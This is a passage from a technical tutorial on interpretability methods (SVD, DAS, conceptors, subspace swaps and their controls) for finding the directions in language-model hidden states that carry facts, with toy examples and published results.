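These are behaviours, and the same method could easily miss a fact, because a large change at a later layer may have nothing to do with the answer. Suppose the later state in the four-prompt example is the earlier one with its first coordinate multiplied by 5. Then the top Jacobian direction again encodes the format. The chain rule connects this construction to the previous one. The gradient at the earlier layer equals $J^{\top}$ times the gradient at the later layer, and this product keeps only the changes that affect $D$.

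### Why format, position and outliers come first

SVD works with squares, so a few large values can outweigh thousands of small ones. For example, if 200 states each have 4,096 coordinates of size about 1, the squares sum to roughly 819,000. If one coordinate of one state is instead 1,000, its square is a million, and the first singular direction will point almost exactly along that coordinate. Centring hardly helps, because subtracting the mean shrinks the outlier by only about a 200th.

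Many trained language models have massive activations, which are hidden-state values far larger than the rest. They occur most often at the first token of the prompt and sometimes at punctuation. If a researcher pools the states of all tokens, the first singular direction will therefore tend to separate the first token from the others. Taking all states from one position, such as the last token, avoids most of this problem. One or two prompts or coordinates may still account for most of the first singular value, so this is worth checking.

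Position can also dominate the weights. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposed the matrices that determine where GPT-2 Small's attention heads attend. In a head that helps copy names, the first singular direction scored the sequence's first token 20 to 25 times higher than later tokens. The paper found similar directions in other heads, whatever the task.

Format tends to rank high because it changes many things at once. A question and a statement differ in their wording, their length and the kind of token that should come next, and the last token's state may reflect all of these. The difference between Paris and Rome is only one of many differences in that state. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) found separate subspaces in a single layer of GPT-2 Small for the current token, the previous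 token, the position and the topic of the text. Any of these can vary more across a mixed set of prompts than one fact does.

### Does ordinary SVD throw facts away?

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, make a stronger claim. They study compression, in which an engineer shrinks a model by keeping only some directions of each layer's input. Ordinary SVD keeps the directions with the most variance. Shihab and colleagues argue that this preserves grammar but loses facts, which they expect to find in directions with little variance and large gradients. Their alternative chooses the projector $P$ that minimises

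$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(g^{\top}(I-P)x\right)^2\right]$$

where $x$ is a centred activation and $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to it. The expression penalises an error only to the extent that it changes the loss. With the logit difference in place of the loss, the four-prompt example gives an error of 9 for keeping the first direction and 0 for keeping the second. (They call the method Fisher-aligned because the average of $gg^{\top}$ approximates the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of sensitivity.)

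The methods were tested on Mistral-7B at half the original rank. The benchmarks were LAMA, in which the model fills in missing facts; MMLU, which consists of exam questions in 57 subjects; and BBH, which tests multi-step reasoning.

| | LAMA | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 54.1 | 62.3 | 49.8 |
| Ordinary SVD | 42.8 | 51.5 | 41.2 |
| Fisher-aligned | 50.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Share of the score lost with SVD | 21% | 17% | 17% |
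| Share of that loss recovered | 67% | 58% | 50% |

The scores clearly support the general point that directions with little variance can matter, but they are weaker evidence for the specific claim about facts. SVD lowered the model's factual score by a fifth, but it also lowered the reasoning score by a sixth. The gradient-based method provides better evidence, since it improved factual scores more than reasoning scores in all five models tested (5.8 to 7.6 points on LAMA, against 2.1 to 4.3 on BBH).

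Shihab and colleagues also recomputed their subspace from false statements. The new subspace overlapped less than 60% with the original, whereas subspaces from different kinds of ordinary text overlapped more than 85%. They take this as evidence that the method finds specifically factual directions. But the model assigns false statements low probability, which changes its gradients in many ways, and the lower overlap may reflect some of those changes instead.

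The proposed score, $\rho$, is meant to find the layers most important to factual knowledge by measuring how strongly activations and gradients vary together. In the four-prompt example, the gradient is the same for every state, so the score is undefined, even though the second coordinate fully determines the answer. A low score is not a good reason to skip a layer where a full-state swap works.

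Compression also keeps far more directions than a search for one fact considers. Keeping the top 2,048 of Mistral's 4,096 directions by variance still damaged recall. Part of the damage probably comes from small errors accumulating over the layers, so it doesn't show that any one layer's discarded directions held the facts. Still, if the top 2,048 can be inadequate, there is little reason to expect the top five to include the one that separates Paris from Rome.

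### Singular directions inside attention heads

Ahmad and colleagues offer the most detailed test of individual singular directions, using the weights of GPT-2 Small. In one of their tasks, the model had to predict the pronoun "he" after "So David is a really great friend, isn't". David's pronoun is closer to a category than to a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but the method would work for either.

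They decomposed the matrices of every attention head and MLP, then gave each singular direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. A direction with a mask of 1 received its normal input. With a mask of 0, it received the input from a corrupted prompt that called for a different answer, and values in between mixed the two. Training adjusted only the masks, to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\|\, p_m\right) + \lambda \sum_k |m_k|$$

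The first term measures how much the masked model's predictions $p_m$ differ from the original predictions $p$, and the second is a penalty that pushes masks toward zero. A direction therefore keeps a high mask only if corrupting its input would change the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

On the pronoun task, 3.2% of the directions had mask values above the cut-off, and the masked model's output matched the original's in 86% of cases. On a task that requires working out which of two people received something, 8.7% of the directions remained and the outputs matched in 77% of cases. On the third task, which requires a year later than a given one, 4.8% remained and the outputs matched in only 33% of cases, so the discarded directions must have mattered too. Choosing directions by mask gave more faithful predictions than keeping those with the largest singular values.

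The pronoun task shows why. The table below lists three directions from the heads' output matrices, with the average activation ($\nu \cdot l_k$) on each kind of prompt. The fifth column is the singular value times the gap between the two averages, which is the typical difference in what the head writes along that direction.

| Direction | Singular value | "He" prompts | "She" prompts | Value × gap | Mask |
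|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7, second | 8.87 | +0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Layer 10, head 9, first | 9.15 | −0.273 | +0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 7, first | 22.07 | +0.755 | +0.774 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |

The third direction has by far the largest singular value, and it promotes words such as "her" and "herself". But it is almost equally active on both kinds of prompt, so it can't determine which pronoun the model uses. It has the same role as the format direction in the four-prompt example.

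To test cause and effect, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activation of each gender direction with its average on prompts of the other gender. For the layer 9 direction on a "he" prompt, this means setting the activation to $-0.453$, where it averages $+0.115$. They added the resulting change,

$$\Delta h = \sum_k \left(a'_k - \nu \cdot l_k\right)\sigma_k\, r_k$$

to the last token's final state, where $a'_k$ is the other gender's average. On 150 "he" prompts, this moved the average logit difference (correct pronoun minus the other) from $+2.53$ to $-1.10$ and flipped 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions. On 156 "she" prompts, it moved the difference from $+2.84$ to $+1.01$ and flipped only 4.7%. Changing just the directions that favour masculine words took the "he" prompts to $+0.60$ and flipped 8.9%. These are the effects of groups of directions. Ahmad and colleagues give no separate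 logit effect for the layer 9 direction.

Their headline logit differences, about $-42$ and $-41$, are much larger, but they multiplied the change by 20 to get them. Without that scaling, the swap gives strong evidence on the "he" prompts and weak evidence on the "she" prompts. They also make the swap after the last layer, so it measures the directions' direct contribution to the logits and leaves out anything that later layers would normally do with the heads' output.

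Why should the singular vectors of a head correspond to anything meaningful? Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, study this question for the query-key matrix $\Omega$, which determines how strongly one token attends to another. Suppose a head should attend only when the attending token has feature $x$ and the attended token has feature $y$. A matrix proportional to $xy^{\top}$ does this well if other features are roughly orthogonal to these two, and its only singular vectors with a nonzero singular value are $x$ and $y$ themselves, scaled to unit length. For a trained head of this kind, they prove that

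$$l_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}x, \qquad r_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}y$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the features of each token spread through the space. If the features spread evenly in all directions, the match is exact. If they crowd together, the inverse matrices tilt the singular vectors away from the features.

In a small artificial model with known features, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, as the crowding varied over a range estimated from GPT-2. A head could align with many pairs of features at once, 20 in one run. When a head had more relevant features than dimensions, some features had to share dimensions, but most of the singular vectors still matched a feature.

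Nobody can compare singular vectors with known features in a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the two being aligned. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few singular vectors should account for the attention. In Pythia-160M, on the task with two people, one to four vectors were typically enough to account for it. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed this concentration, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The largest contributions often came from the vectors with the smallest singular values.

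This is good evidence that individual singular vectors in some heads have meaningful functions, and further evidence against choosing them by the size of their singular values. But it concerns where a head attends. In factual recall, such a vector might explain how the last token of the prompt attends to "Tower" and yet contain no information about Paris.

### Learning a subspace from swaps

DAS skips the ranking and searches directly for directions whose swap changes the answer. To learn a subspace for the city, a researcher would do the following:

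1. Make pairs of prompts and decide what each swap should produce. With the Eiffel Tower as the source and the Colosseum as the target, a swap of the city should produce "Paris".
2. Fix the layer, the token position and the rank $k$, and start with a random $d \times k$ matrix $U$ whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors.
3. Run the source prompt and save its hidden state, then run the target prompt up to the same layer.
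4. Swap the part of the state inside the subspace, which gives $h'$, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss, $-\log P(\text{Paris} \mid h')$.
6. Adjust $U$ to lower the loss, keeping its columns orthogonal and of unit length. The model's own weights stay fixed.
7. Repeat over many pairs, then measure the effect on pairs that were not in the training set.

In the four-prompt example with $k = 1$, the matrix $U$ is a single direction at some angle $\theta$ from the format axis. Swapping from the Eiffel question into the Colosseum question gives a logit difference of

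$$D' = -3 + 6\sin^2\theta$$

At 10 degrees, $D'$ is $-2.82$ and the loss is 2.88 (counting only the two cities as possible answers). At 45 degrees, $D'$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training keeps turning the direction until it reaches 90 degrees, the answer axis, where $D'$ is $+3$ and the loss is 0.05.

The training pairs need to be balanced between questions and statements. If every source were the Eiffel question and every target the Colosseum statement, the loss would be lowest at about 48 degrees, where the swap turns the difference in format into a logit difference of $+30$. Adding pairs with the two formats reversed brings the angle with the lowest loss back to 90 degrees.

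DAS takes more compute than an SVD because every training step runs the target prompt and then backpropagates through the later layers. It also has many parameters to fit (16,384 for four directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions), so a few dozen pairs can leave $U$ badly underdetermined. Because training favors any direction that produces the desired answer, DAS may find directions that do so without carrying the fact.

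### Splitting the space without an answer

DAS also requires the researcher to say in advance what the subspace should represent. Huang and Hahn developed an alternative, neighbour distance minimisation, that uses only hidden states. They start from the observation that many properties of a text exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, and a landmark in Paris isn't also in Rome. If a subspace holds just one such property, the states should form tight groups inside it. A subspace that mixes two properties has more combinations to accommodate, so the states spread out. The method works as follows:

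1. Collect hidden states and rotate them all with an orthogonal matrix $R$.
2. Divide the rotated coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
3. Within each block, find every state's nearest neighbour.
4. Adjust $R$ to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, summed over the blocks.
5. From time to time, estimate how much the blocks reveal about one another, and merge any two that share too much information.
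6. Stop when no pair of blocks exceeds the threshold.

The four-prompt example shows how this differs from ranking by variance. Along the original axes, each state shares its first coordinate with one other state and its second with another, so every nearest-neighbour distance is zero. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each state is 1.41 from its nearest neighbour in both blocks, for a total of 2.83. The method would therefore recover the format axis and the city axis, even though one has 100 times the variance of the other. It wouldn't show which axis affects the answer, so the researcher would still have to swap each block to find out.

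Huang and Hahn ran such swaps in GPT-2 Small, at places where earlier work had shown what information the model uses, such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if one block has nearly all the effect. Their method averaged 0.71. Blocks of the same sizes built from PCA directions averaged 0.38 when the smallest blocks received the directions with the most variance and 0.32 when they received those with the least. A random rotation averaged 0.21. The 0.71 comes from the best of several training settings and is probably a little high, but the gap to PCA is large.

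One of Huang and Hahn's experiments comes close to factual recall. Each prompt began with a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and ended with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" for the model to complete. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the prompt's answer ("Literature") about 60% of the time and otherwise gave the answer it had learned in training ("Physics"). Huang and Hahn then took states from a prompt that replaced Planck with an invented person, about whom the model could have learned nothing in training. They inserted one block of these states, 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, at every token of the original prompt. With this change, the model gave the prompt's answer every time.

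A test of the opposite route replaced only the first mention of Planck with the invented name, so the false statement was no longer about him. Inserting the same 256-dimensional block from this prompt didn't make the trained answer more common. A different, 64-dimensional block mattered when the model followed the text. The two blocks seem to belong to two ways of reaching an answer, one from the model's training and one from the prompt. These results are averages over more than 500 prompts, so they don't isolate the link between Planck and physics. The blocks also span many more than a few directions, partly because the method starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions and can only merge them. To find a few directions for one fact, a researcher would still have to decompose paired differences inside such a block.

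## Choosing the number of directions and freezing them

An SVD orders the directions but doesn't determine how many to keep, and standard DAS needs a rank before training starts. A swap with too few directions may fail to transfer the answer, while one with too many approaches a full-state swap and succeeds regardless of what the subspace contains. The researcher needs a rule for choosing the rank, and then has to keep that rank and every other setting fixed for the test prompts.

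### Three rules for the rank

Suppose the later layers compute the logit difference as $D = w \cdot h$, and let $\delta = h_{\text{source}} - h$. Swapping the directions $u_1, \ldots, u_k$ then changes $D$ by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} (w \cdot u_j)(u_j \cdot \delta)$$

A direction contributes only if the two states differ along it and the later layers respond to it. Its contribution can be negative, so adding a direction can weaken the effect.

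The rule that takes the least compute keeps directions until they account for a set share of the variance, such as 90%. It needs no swaps, but it depends only on how far the states spread along each direction, not on $w$. In the earlier four-prompt example, it keeps only the format direction, which accounts for 99% of the variance but has no effect on the answer.

The share can also be uninformative in real models. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, studied sentiment, political leaning and depression, and compared layers instead of ranks. They checked whether the share held by a layer's top ten directions tracked how well a probe could read the concept there. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.95, depending on the test set. In Qwen2.5-3B it was between −0.01 and 0.30, because very few directions dominated the states. (They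 hadn't subtracted the mean, which may be part of the reason.)

The second rule adds directions until the swap reproduces a set share of the full-state swap's effect, say 80%. This accounts for both factors in the sum, but it can mislead when the full-state swap has little effect. In the negation study, four directions reproduced 95% of the full-state effect on cities in Qwen3.5-9B, but the full-state swap closed only 13% of the gap. The rule would therefore have accepted a subspace with little effect on the answer.

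The third rule picks the rank that works best on validation prompts, which were not used to find the directions. This penalises directions that fit only the original pairs, but when several ranks have similar scores, noise can determine which one comes out best. *The Confidence Manifold* built subspaces of different sizes to predict whether an answer is correct, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one. For Qwen2-7B, the AUC was 0.892, 0.894, 0.896 and 0.890 at 3, 4, 5 and 8 dimensions, with a standard deviation between data splits of 0.010 to 0.015. Five dimensions scored highest, but another split could easily have favoured four or eight. A sensible convention is to take the smallest rank whose score is within the noise of the best.

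Choosing the layer first also makes sense, because the layer can affect the AUC more than the number of dimensions does. In one model in *The Confidence Manifold*, the AUC of a five-dimensional subspace ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across layers. At the best layer, going from one dimension to five raised the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.92.

### Reading a rank curve

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, measured the effect of swaps at several ranks. Their evidence concerns values stated in the prompt, not facts learned in training. A typical prompt gives a cup one colour in reality (blue) and another in a painting (green), and ends with "Consider the cup." With DAS, they learned a subspace at the final "cup", in layer 34 of Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers. A swap succeeds if the model gives the painting's colour. These are the success rates on held-out prompts in one training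 run:

| Subspace | Success rate | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.583 | 0% |
| Average difference, rank 1 | 0.583 | 0% |
| Learned, rank 1 | 0.883 | 72% |
| Learned, rank 2 | 0.967 | 92% |
| Learned, rank 4, 8 or 16 | 1.000 | 100% |

The last column corrects for the random direction. If $F_k$ is the success rate at rank $k$, it equals

$$\frac{F_k - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

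At rank 1 this is $0.300 / 0.417$, or 72%. The correction can change the choice of rank. With a threshold of 85%, the raw rates would lead to rank 1 and the corrected rates to rank 2.

The run in the table probably makes rank 1 look weaker than it is. Over three runs, one learned direction averaged 0.96 (ranging from 0.88 to 1.00) and random directions averaged 0.56, so the learned direction achieved about 91% of the possible gain over random. The corrected figures for higher ranks also use a rank-1 floor. For a learned rank-4 subspace, a random rank-4 subspace would be a fairer comparison because it moves more of the state than a single random direction.

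A floor of 0.583 is surprising because an ordinary swap along one random direction out of some 2,000 would hardly change the state. Steele and colleagues attribute the floor to leakage, meaning that the inserted state carries the painting's colour along almost any direction. Anyone repeating the test should also count how often the model gives the painting's colour with no swap.

One random direction isn't enough for a baseline. In a separate experiment, Steele and colleagues added a vector to the state instead of swapping part of it. Three random directions at the same layer gave success rates between 0.02 and 0.57. Their average-difference vector scored 0.48, so whether it seemed to work depended on which random direction it was compared with. They then drew 20 random directions and tuned the strength of each the same way they tuned the real vector's. The random scores ranged from 0.16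 to 0.58, so 0.48 was not unusual.

The necessary rank also depends on what the subspace has to do. In Pythia-2.8B, a single learned direction succeeded every time on the kind of context it was trained for. Steele and colleagues then tested subspaces on other kinds of context, for example by applying one learned from hypotheticals to beliefs and past events. They scored this transfer on a scale where 0 means the subspace did no better than a random one and 1 means it worked as well as on its own kind of context. Four dimensions did about as well as eight, but cutting the rank to two lowered the score by 0.22. So testing a claim that a subspace works across wordings or relations requires validation prompts that vary in the same way.

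### Predicting an answer and controlling it

The number of dimensions needed to predict an answer can differ from the number needed to control it. Suppose that in questions the state is $(1, 1)$ for Paris and $(-1, -1)$ for Rome, while in statements it is $(1, -1)$ for Paris and $(-1, 1)$ for Rome. The first coordinate predicts the city in both formats. Suppose also that the later layers use the first coordinate in questions and the negative of the second in statements. Swapping the first coordinate then changes the answer only in questions. No other single direction flips the answer in both formats either, so controlling the answer takes two dimensions even though one is enough to predict it.

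*The Confidence Manifold* gives both counts for answer correctness, which is a property of many facts at once. Across 11 models, the supervised subspaces predicted correctness best with 2 to 8 dimensions and did worse with more. In GPT-2, the AUC fell from 0.758 at 3 dimensions to 0.621 at 32. In five of the models, DAS scored best with 1 to 5 dimensions, which the paper treats as an upper bound on the number of causal dimensions.

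That second count is weaker evidence of control than it sounds, because DAS ran on stored hidden states and was trained to flip a classifier's prediction of correctness, not the model's output. The score was again an AUC, and it barely changed with rank. One dimension came within 0.011 of the best score in every model, and 32 dimensions came within 0.034. These results show how few dimensions a classifier needs to use the signal. To find how many dimensions control a factual answer, a researcher has to count changes in the model's output, as Steele and colleagues did for colours.

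### A hard cut-off or a soft one

A hard cut-off gives direction $k$ full weight and direction $k+1$ none, even if their singular values are almost equal. A conceptor is a matrix that grades the weights instead. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, introduced conceptors, which come from earlier work on recurrent networks, as a way to steer language models. Let $\lambda_j$ be the squared singular value of direction $j$ divided by the number of prompts. Its weight is

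$$\gamma_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \alpha^{-2}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$, called the aperture, sets how much gets through, and the sum of the weights serves as a soft count of dimensions.

In the four-prompt example, $\lambda$ is 100 for the format direction and 1 for the answer direction. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 0.99 and 0.50, and the soft count is 1.49. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights fall to 0.50 and 0.01. No aperture gives the answer direction more weight than the format direction. A conceptor therefore removes the sharp boundary but still ranks directions by variance, and the researcher has to choose $\alpha$ instead of $k$.

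Soft weights also make a swap harder to interpret. If $C$ is the conceptor, the soft swap is $h' = h + C(h_{\text{source}} - h)$. With $\alpha = 1$, a swap from the Eiffel question into the Colosseum question moves the answer coordinate only halfway, so the logit difference goes from −3 to 0. The same result could come from a subspace that contains only half of what the later layers use.

The difference matters more for removal tests, because a soft filter shrinks directions without deleting them. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) trained new probes to detect traits such as sycophancy after different edits to the hidden states. The probes' accuracy was 0.893 with no edit, with the soft filter $I - C$, and with a random direction removed. It fell to 0.663 when LEACE, a method designed to erase linear information, removed one direction.

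*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses soft weights only during training. Its version of DAS puts adjustable masks on the rotated dimensions, and training gradually pushes each mask to 0 or 1, leaving a hard subspace. The method therefore learns the rank along with the directions. That rank still comes from the training prompts, so it needs the same held-out test as one chosen by hand.

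### What to freeze

The main experiment by Razdan and Balamurugan shows why freezing the directions isn't enough. They changed each state to

$$h' = m + \beta(I - C)(h - m)$$

where $m$ is the mean state for a trait and $\beta$ is a scale. The matrix $I - C$ should suppress the trait's main directions. But the whole formula multiplies the deviation along direction $j$ by $\beta/(1 + \alpha^2\lambda_j)$. With their settings, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 2$, the multipliers in the four-prompt example would be 1.6 and almost 2, so both directions get larger. The same happened in every direction for all seven traits in all three of their models, where the smallest multiplier was 1.66.

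They then removed $C$ but kept the mean and the scale. Across 12 combinations of model and trait, the average trait scores with and without $C$ differed by at most 5.25 points out of 100, and every confidence interval included zero. However, the intervals were wide enough to allow a real effect, and 285 of the 480 pairs of responses differed in wording. Comparing only with the unmodified model could have led them to attribute an effect of the mean and the scale to the directions.

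Subtracting the mean can make a large difference by itself. Postmus and Abreu steered GPT-J, a 2021 model, to name a country's capital by adding an average hidden state. Mean-centring that vector raised the best accuracy from 32.0% to 63.9%. The mean cancels in a plain subspace swap, but it matters when removing a subspace. If the answer coordinate is normally 39 or 41, depending on the city, setting it to zero creates a state unlike any the model produces. Setting it to the mean of 40 removes only the difference between the cities.

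Before running the test prompts, the researcher should record:

| Setting | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Directions | The matrix $U$ itself, because repeating the SVD on test prompts gives a different one |
| Mean | The vector, and the prompts it came from |
| Rank | $k$, or the aperture of a conceptor |
| Layer | The layer, and whether the state comes before or after normalisation |
| Token position | A rule that works for names of any length, such as the last subject token |
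| Scale | The multiplier, which is 1 for a plain swap |
| Metric | The score, the random floor and the threshold for success |

It is easy to forget to freeze the threshold too. Steele and colleagues decided in advance that a transfer score of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.73 and Falcon3-3B averaged 0.71, with individual runs as low as 0.67 and 0.66, respectively. If they had chosen the threshold after seeing these scores, they could have made either model fail by setting it at 0.75. If a frozen subspace fails, the researcher can change it, but the next test needs fresh prompts.

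### Splitting by fact, template and relation

Suppose a researcher writes 40 landmarks into 5 templates, giving 200 prompts, and randomly sets aside 40 prompts for testing. Any given test prompt has about a 99.9% chance of sharing its landmark with a training prompt. A subspace that only fitted the model's states for the Eiffel Tower would then pass a test on the Eiffel Tower in another wording. Splitting pairs at random has the same problem, because each landmark belongs to many pairs. The split therefore has to be by landmark, with both members of each pair drawn from the same side.

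A split by fact puts every prompt about a landmark in the same set, either training or test. The answer can still leak, since the Eiffel Tower may be in the training set and the Louvre, which is also in Paris, in the test set. This is fine for testing whether the subspace carries "Paris", but testing whether it carries whichever city is the answer also requires cities that are not in the training set.

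A split by template holds out prompts with a particular wording, such as "Question: Where is the Eiffel Tower? Answer:". Without this split, the subspace may depend on a format that all the prompts share. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on one way of describing a painting, and the subspace worked in at least 98% of cases with paraphrases such as "shows" and "depicts".

A split by relation holds out, for example, the year each landmark opened. The researcher has to state the prediction first, because a subspace for the location should not affect the year, whereas a subspace for the landmark's identity should change it.

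Holding out both landmarks and templates leaves few prompts for testing. Training on 30 landmarks and 4 templates, for example, leaves only 10 of the 200 prompts with both a new landmark and a new template. Choosing the rank also requires a separate validation set. In their erasure experiment, Razdan and Balamurugan used 120 examples to fit the edit, 40 to train the new probe and 40 for the final test. They ran one version in which the sets shared no questions and another in which they shared no templates, and erasure outperformed the soft filter in both.

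### Two stability checks

If a subspace reflects the model and not the particular facts used to compute it, a different sample of facts should give a similar subspace. To test this, the researcher can split the training facts into two halves and compute subspaces $U_A$ and $U_B$ of the same rank, one from each half.

The first check compares their directions. The singular values of $U_A^{\top}U_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles, which start with the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Their mean square summarises the overlap:

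$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\left\|U_A^{\top}U_B\right\|_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $k/d$, or about 0.001 for four directions in 4,096 dimensions, but this baseline is too easy to beat. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found overlaps of about 0.19 between their ten-dimensional subspaces for sentiment and political leaning, and 0.34 between those for sentiment and depression. An overlap of 0.3 between subspaces from two halves of the data may therefore reflect structure common to many prompts. The overlap with a subspace for another relation at the same layer is a better baseline.

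In the second check, the researcher uses $U_A$ for swaps between facts in half B and $U_B$ for swaps between facts in half A. The researcher then compares each result with that of the half's own subspace, after correcting both for a random floor.

Similar directions can have very different effects. In the four-prompt example, suppose two directions are tilted 10 degrees from the answer axis on opposite sides, so the angle between them is 20 degrees and their overlap is 0.88. A swap from the Eiffel question into the Colosseum statement has a format difference of 20 and an answer difference of only 2, so even a small tilt makes the result depend heavily on format. Swapping along one direction moves the logit difference from −3 to about +13, while swapping along the other moves it to about −7.

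Similar effects don't require similar directions either, because the model may store the answer more than once. In Jiang's example, a value is written twice, with $(1, 1)$ for Paris and $(-1, -1)$ for Rome. If the later layers answer "Paris" when either coordinate is positive, swapping either coordinate from a Paris prompt into a Rome prompt flips the answer. If DAS finds the first coordinate on one half of the data and the second on the other half, the two subspaces are orthogonal, but these swaps have the same effect in both.

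Steele and colleagues found a partial case of this in Falcon3-3B. They gave the model a colour and a rule assigning objects to Anna or Ben by colour, then trained one subspace to change the reported colour and another to change the recipient. The two subspaces were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.17, but the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases (some of which may be leakage). In Qwen2.5-3B, where the average cosine was 0.11, the colour subspace never changed the recipient. The angles alone would not have revealed this difference.

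An average success rate can also hide facts for which the subspace doesn't work. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) keeps a DAS subspace fixed and runs swaps both ways between every pair of inputs. It links two inputs if both swaps succeed, then looks for densely linked groups. With 40 landmarks, this takes 1,560 swaps. It would distinguish a subspace that works moderately well for all the landmarks from one that works perfectly for some and fails for the rest.

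## Intervening on the subspace and controlling for false effects

A researcher with a frozen subspace can remove it, keep only it, swap it, or push the state along it. To see how these operations differ, suppose that one coordinate $a$ carries the city. The coordinate is 41 in the Eiffel Tower prompt and 39 in the Colosseum prompt. The later layers compute the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, as $3(a - 40)$. In the table, $\mu$ is the mean of the two states and $u$ is the unit vector along the coordinate.

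| Operation | New state $h'$ | Eiffel Tower | Colosseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h$ | +3 | −3 |
| Remove | $h - P(h - \mu)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only | $\mu + P(h - \mu)$ | +3 | −3 |
| Swap with the other landmark | $h + P(h_{\text{source}} - h)$ | −3 | +3 |
| Scale by 3 | $h + 2P(h - \mu)$ | +9 | −9 |
| Add 5 | $h + 5u$ | +18 | +12 |

Removing the subspace tests whether the model depends on it. If the removal reduces the Eiffel Tower's logit difference from +3 to 0, the model's preference for Paris depended on something in the subspace, though perhaps only on the information that a city comes next.

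Keeping only the subspace and replacing everything else with its average tests whether the subspace is sufficient. With four directions out of 4,096, this overwrites almost the whole state, so the result depends on which prompts supply the average. Averaging over statements about where landmarks are preserves the information that a city name in English comes next. If that information is lost, as it is with an average over unrelated text, the model may fail even if the subspace holds Paris.

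Swapping tests whether the subspace controls the model's answer, and its predicted result is more specific than those of the other interventions. Damaging a state can easily stop a model from answering "Paris", but it is unlikely to make the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower and "Paris" for the Colosseum.

A large addition is the weakest evidence that a direction carries a fact. If $w$ is the sensitivity of the logit difference to the state, adding $\alpha u$ changes the difference by about $\alpha(w \cdot u)$. Any direction that isn't exactly orthogonal to $w$ will therefore flip the answer if $\alpha$ is large enough and has the right sign. Even a direction with $w \cdot u = 0.01$ would flip the Colosseum prompt after a push of just over 300. The strength of an addition should therefore be reported in units of the natural gap between the two answers, as with the factor of 20 in the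 pronoun experiment by Ahmad and colleagues. In the table that gap is 2, so adding 5 is two and a half times the difference between Paris and Rome.

### What replaces the removed part

Some researchers remove a subspace by setting the component of $h$ in it to zero, with $h' = h - Ph$. In the example this sets $a$ to 0, so the logit difference becomes −120 for both landmarks, as if the removal had added a very strong preference for "Rome".

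Replacing the subspace part with its mean avoids this, but the mean has to come from a balanced set of prompts. If nine in ten reference prompts are about Paris, the mean of $a$ is 40.8 and the logit difference after removal is +2.4. The researcher would wrongly conclude that most of the preference for Paris lies outside the subspace. Even a balanced mean can be a value that no prompt produces, as 40 is here. The researcher can instead insert the subspace part from many randomly chosen prompts, one at a time, and average the results, so that each inserted value is one the model does produce.

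Normalisation causes a further side effect. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP part receives it. If that length is 1, normalisation turns the state $(3, 4)$ into $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the first coordinate leaves $(0, 4)$, which normalisation turns into $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate is now 25% larger after normalisation, although the edit didn't change it. Removing a subspace unrelated to the city can therefore raise the logit difference.

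A large addition instead weakens the influence of the rest of the state. Adding 12 to the first coordinate gives $(15, 4)$, which normalization rescales to about $(0.97, 0.26)$, so the second coordinate loses two thirds of its influence. If that coordinate supported the original answer, weakening it would have helped to flip the answer. To measure this effect, a researcher can repeat the run with the divisor from the unedited state. In the removal example, the second coordinate then stays at 0.8.

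### The share of the full effect

Suppose an Eiffel Tower prompt has a clean logit difference of +4. A full-state swap from the Colosseum gives −3, a subspace swap gives −2, and a random subspace with the same rank and size of edit gives 3.6. The shares of the full effect are

$$\frac{4 - (-2)}{4 - (-3)} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 86\%, \qquad \frac{4 - 3.6}{4 - (-3)} = \frac{0.4}{7} \approx 6\%$$

We can infer that the complement accounts for the other 14% only if the later layers are roughly linear between the two states. If swapping the complement leaves the difference at +4, its share is 0%, and the missing 14% appears only when both parts are swapped together. If swapping the complement gives −1, its share is 71% and the two shares add up to 157%. In that case, the answer is available in both the subspace and the complement, even though the subspace's share is 86%.

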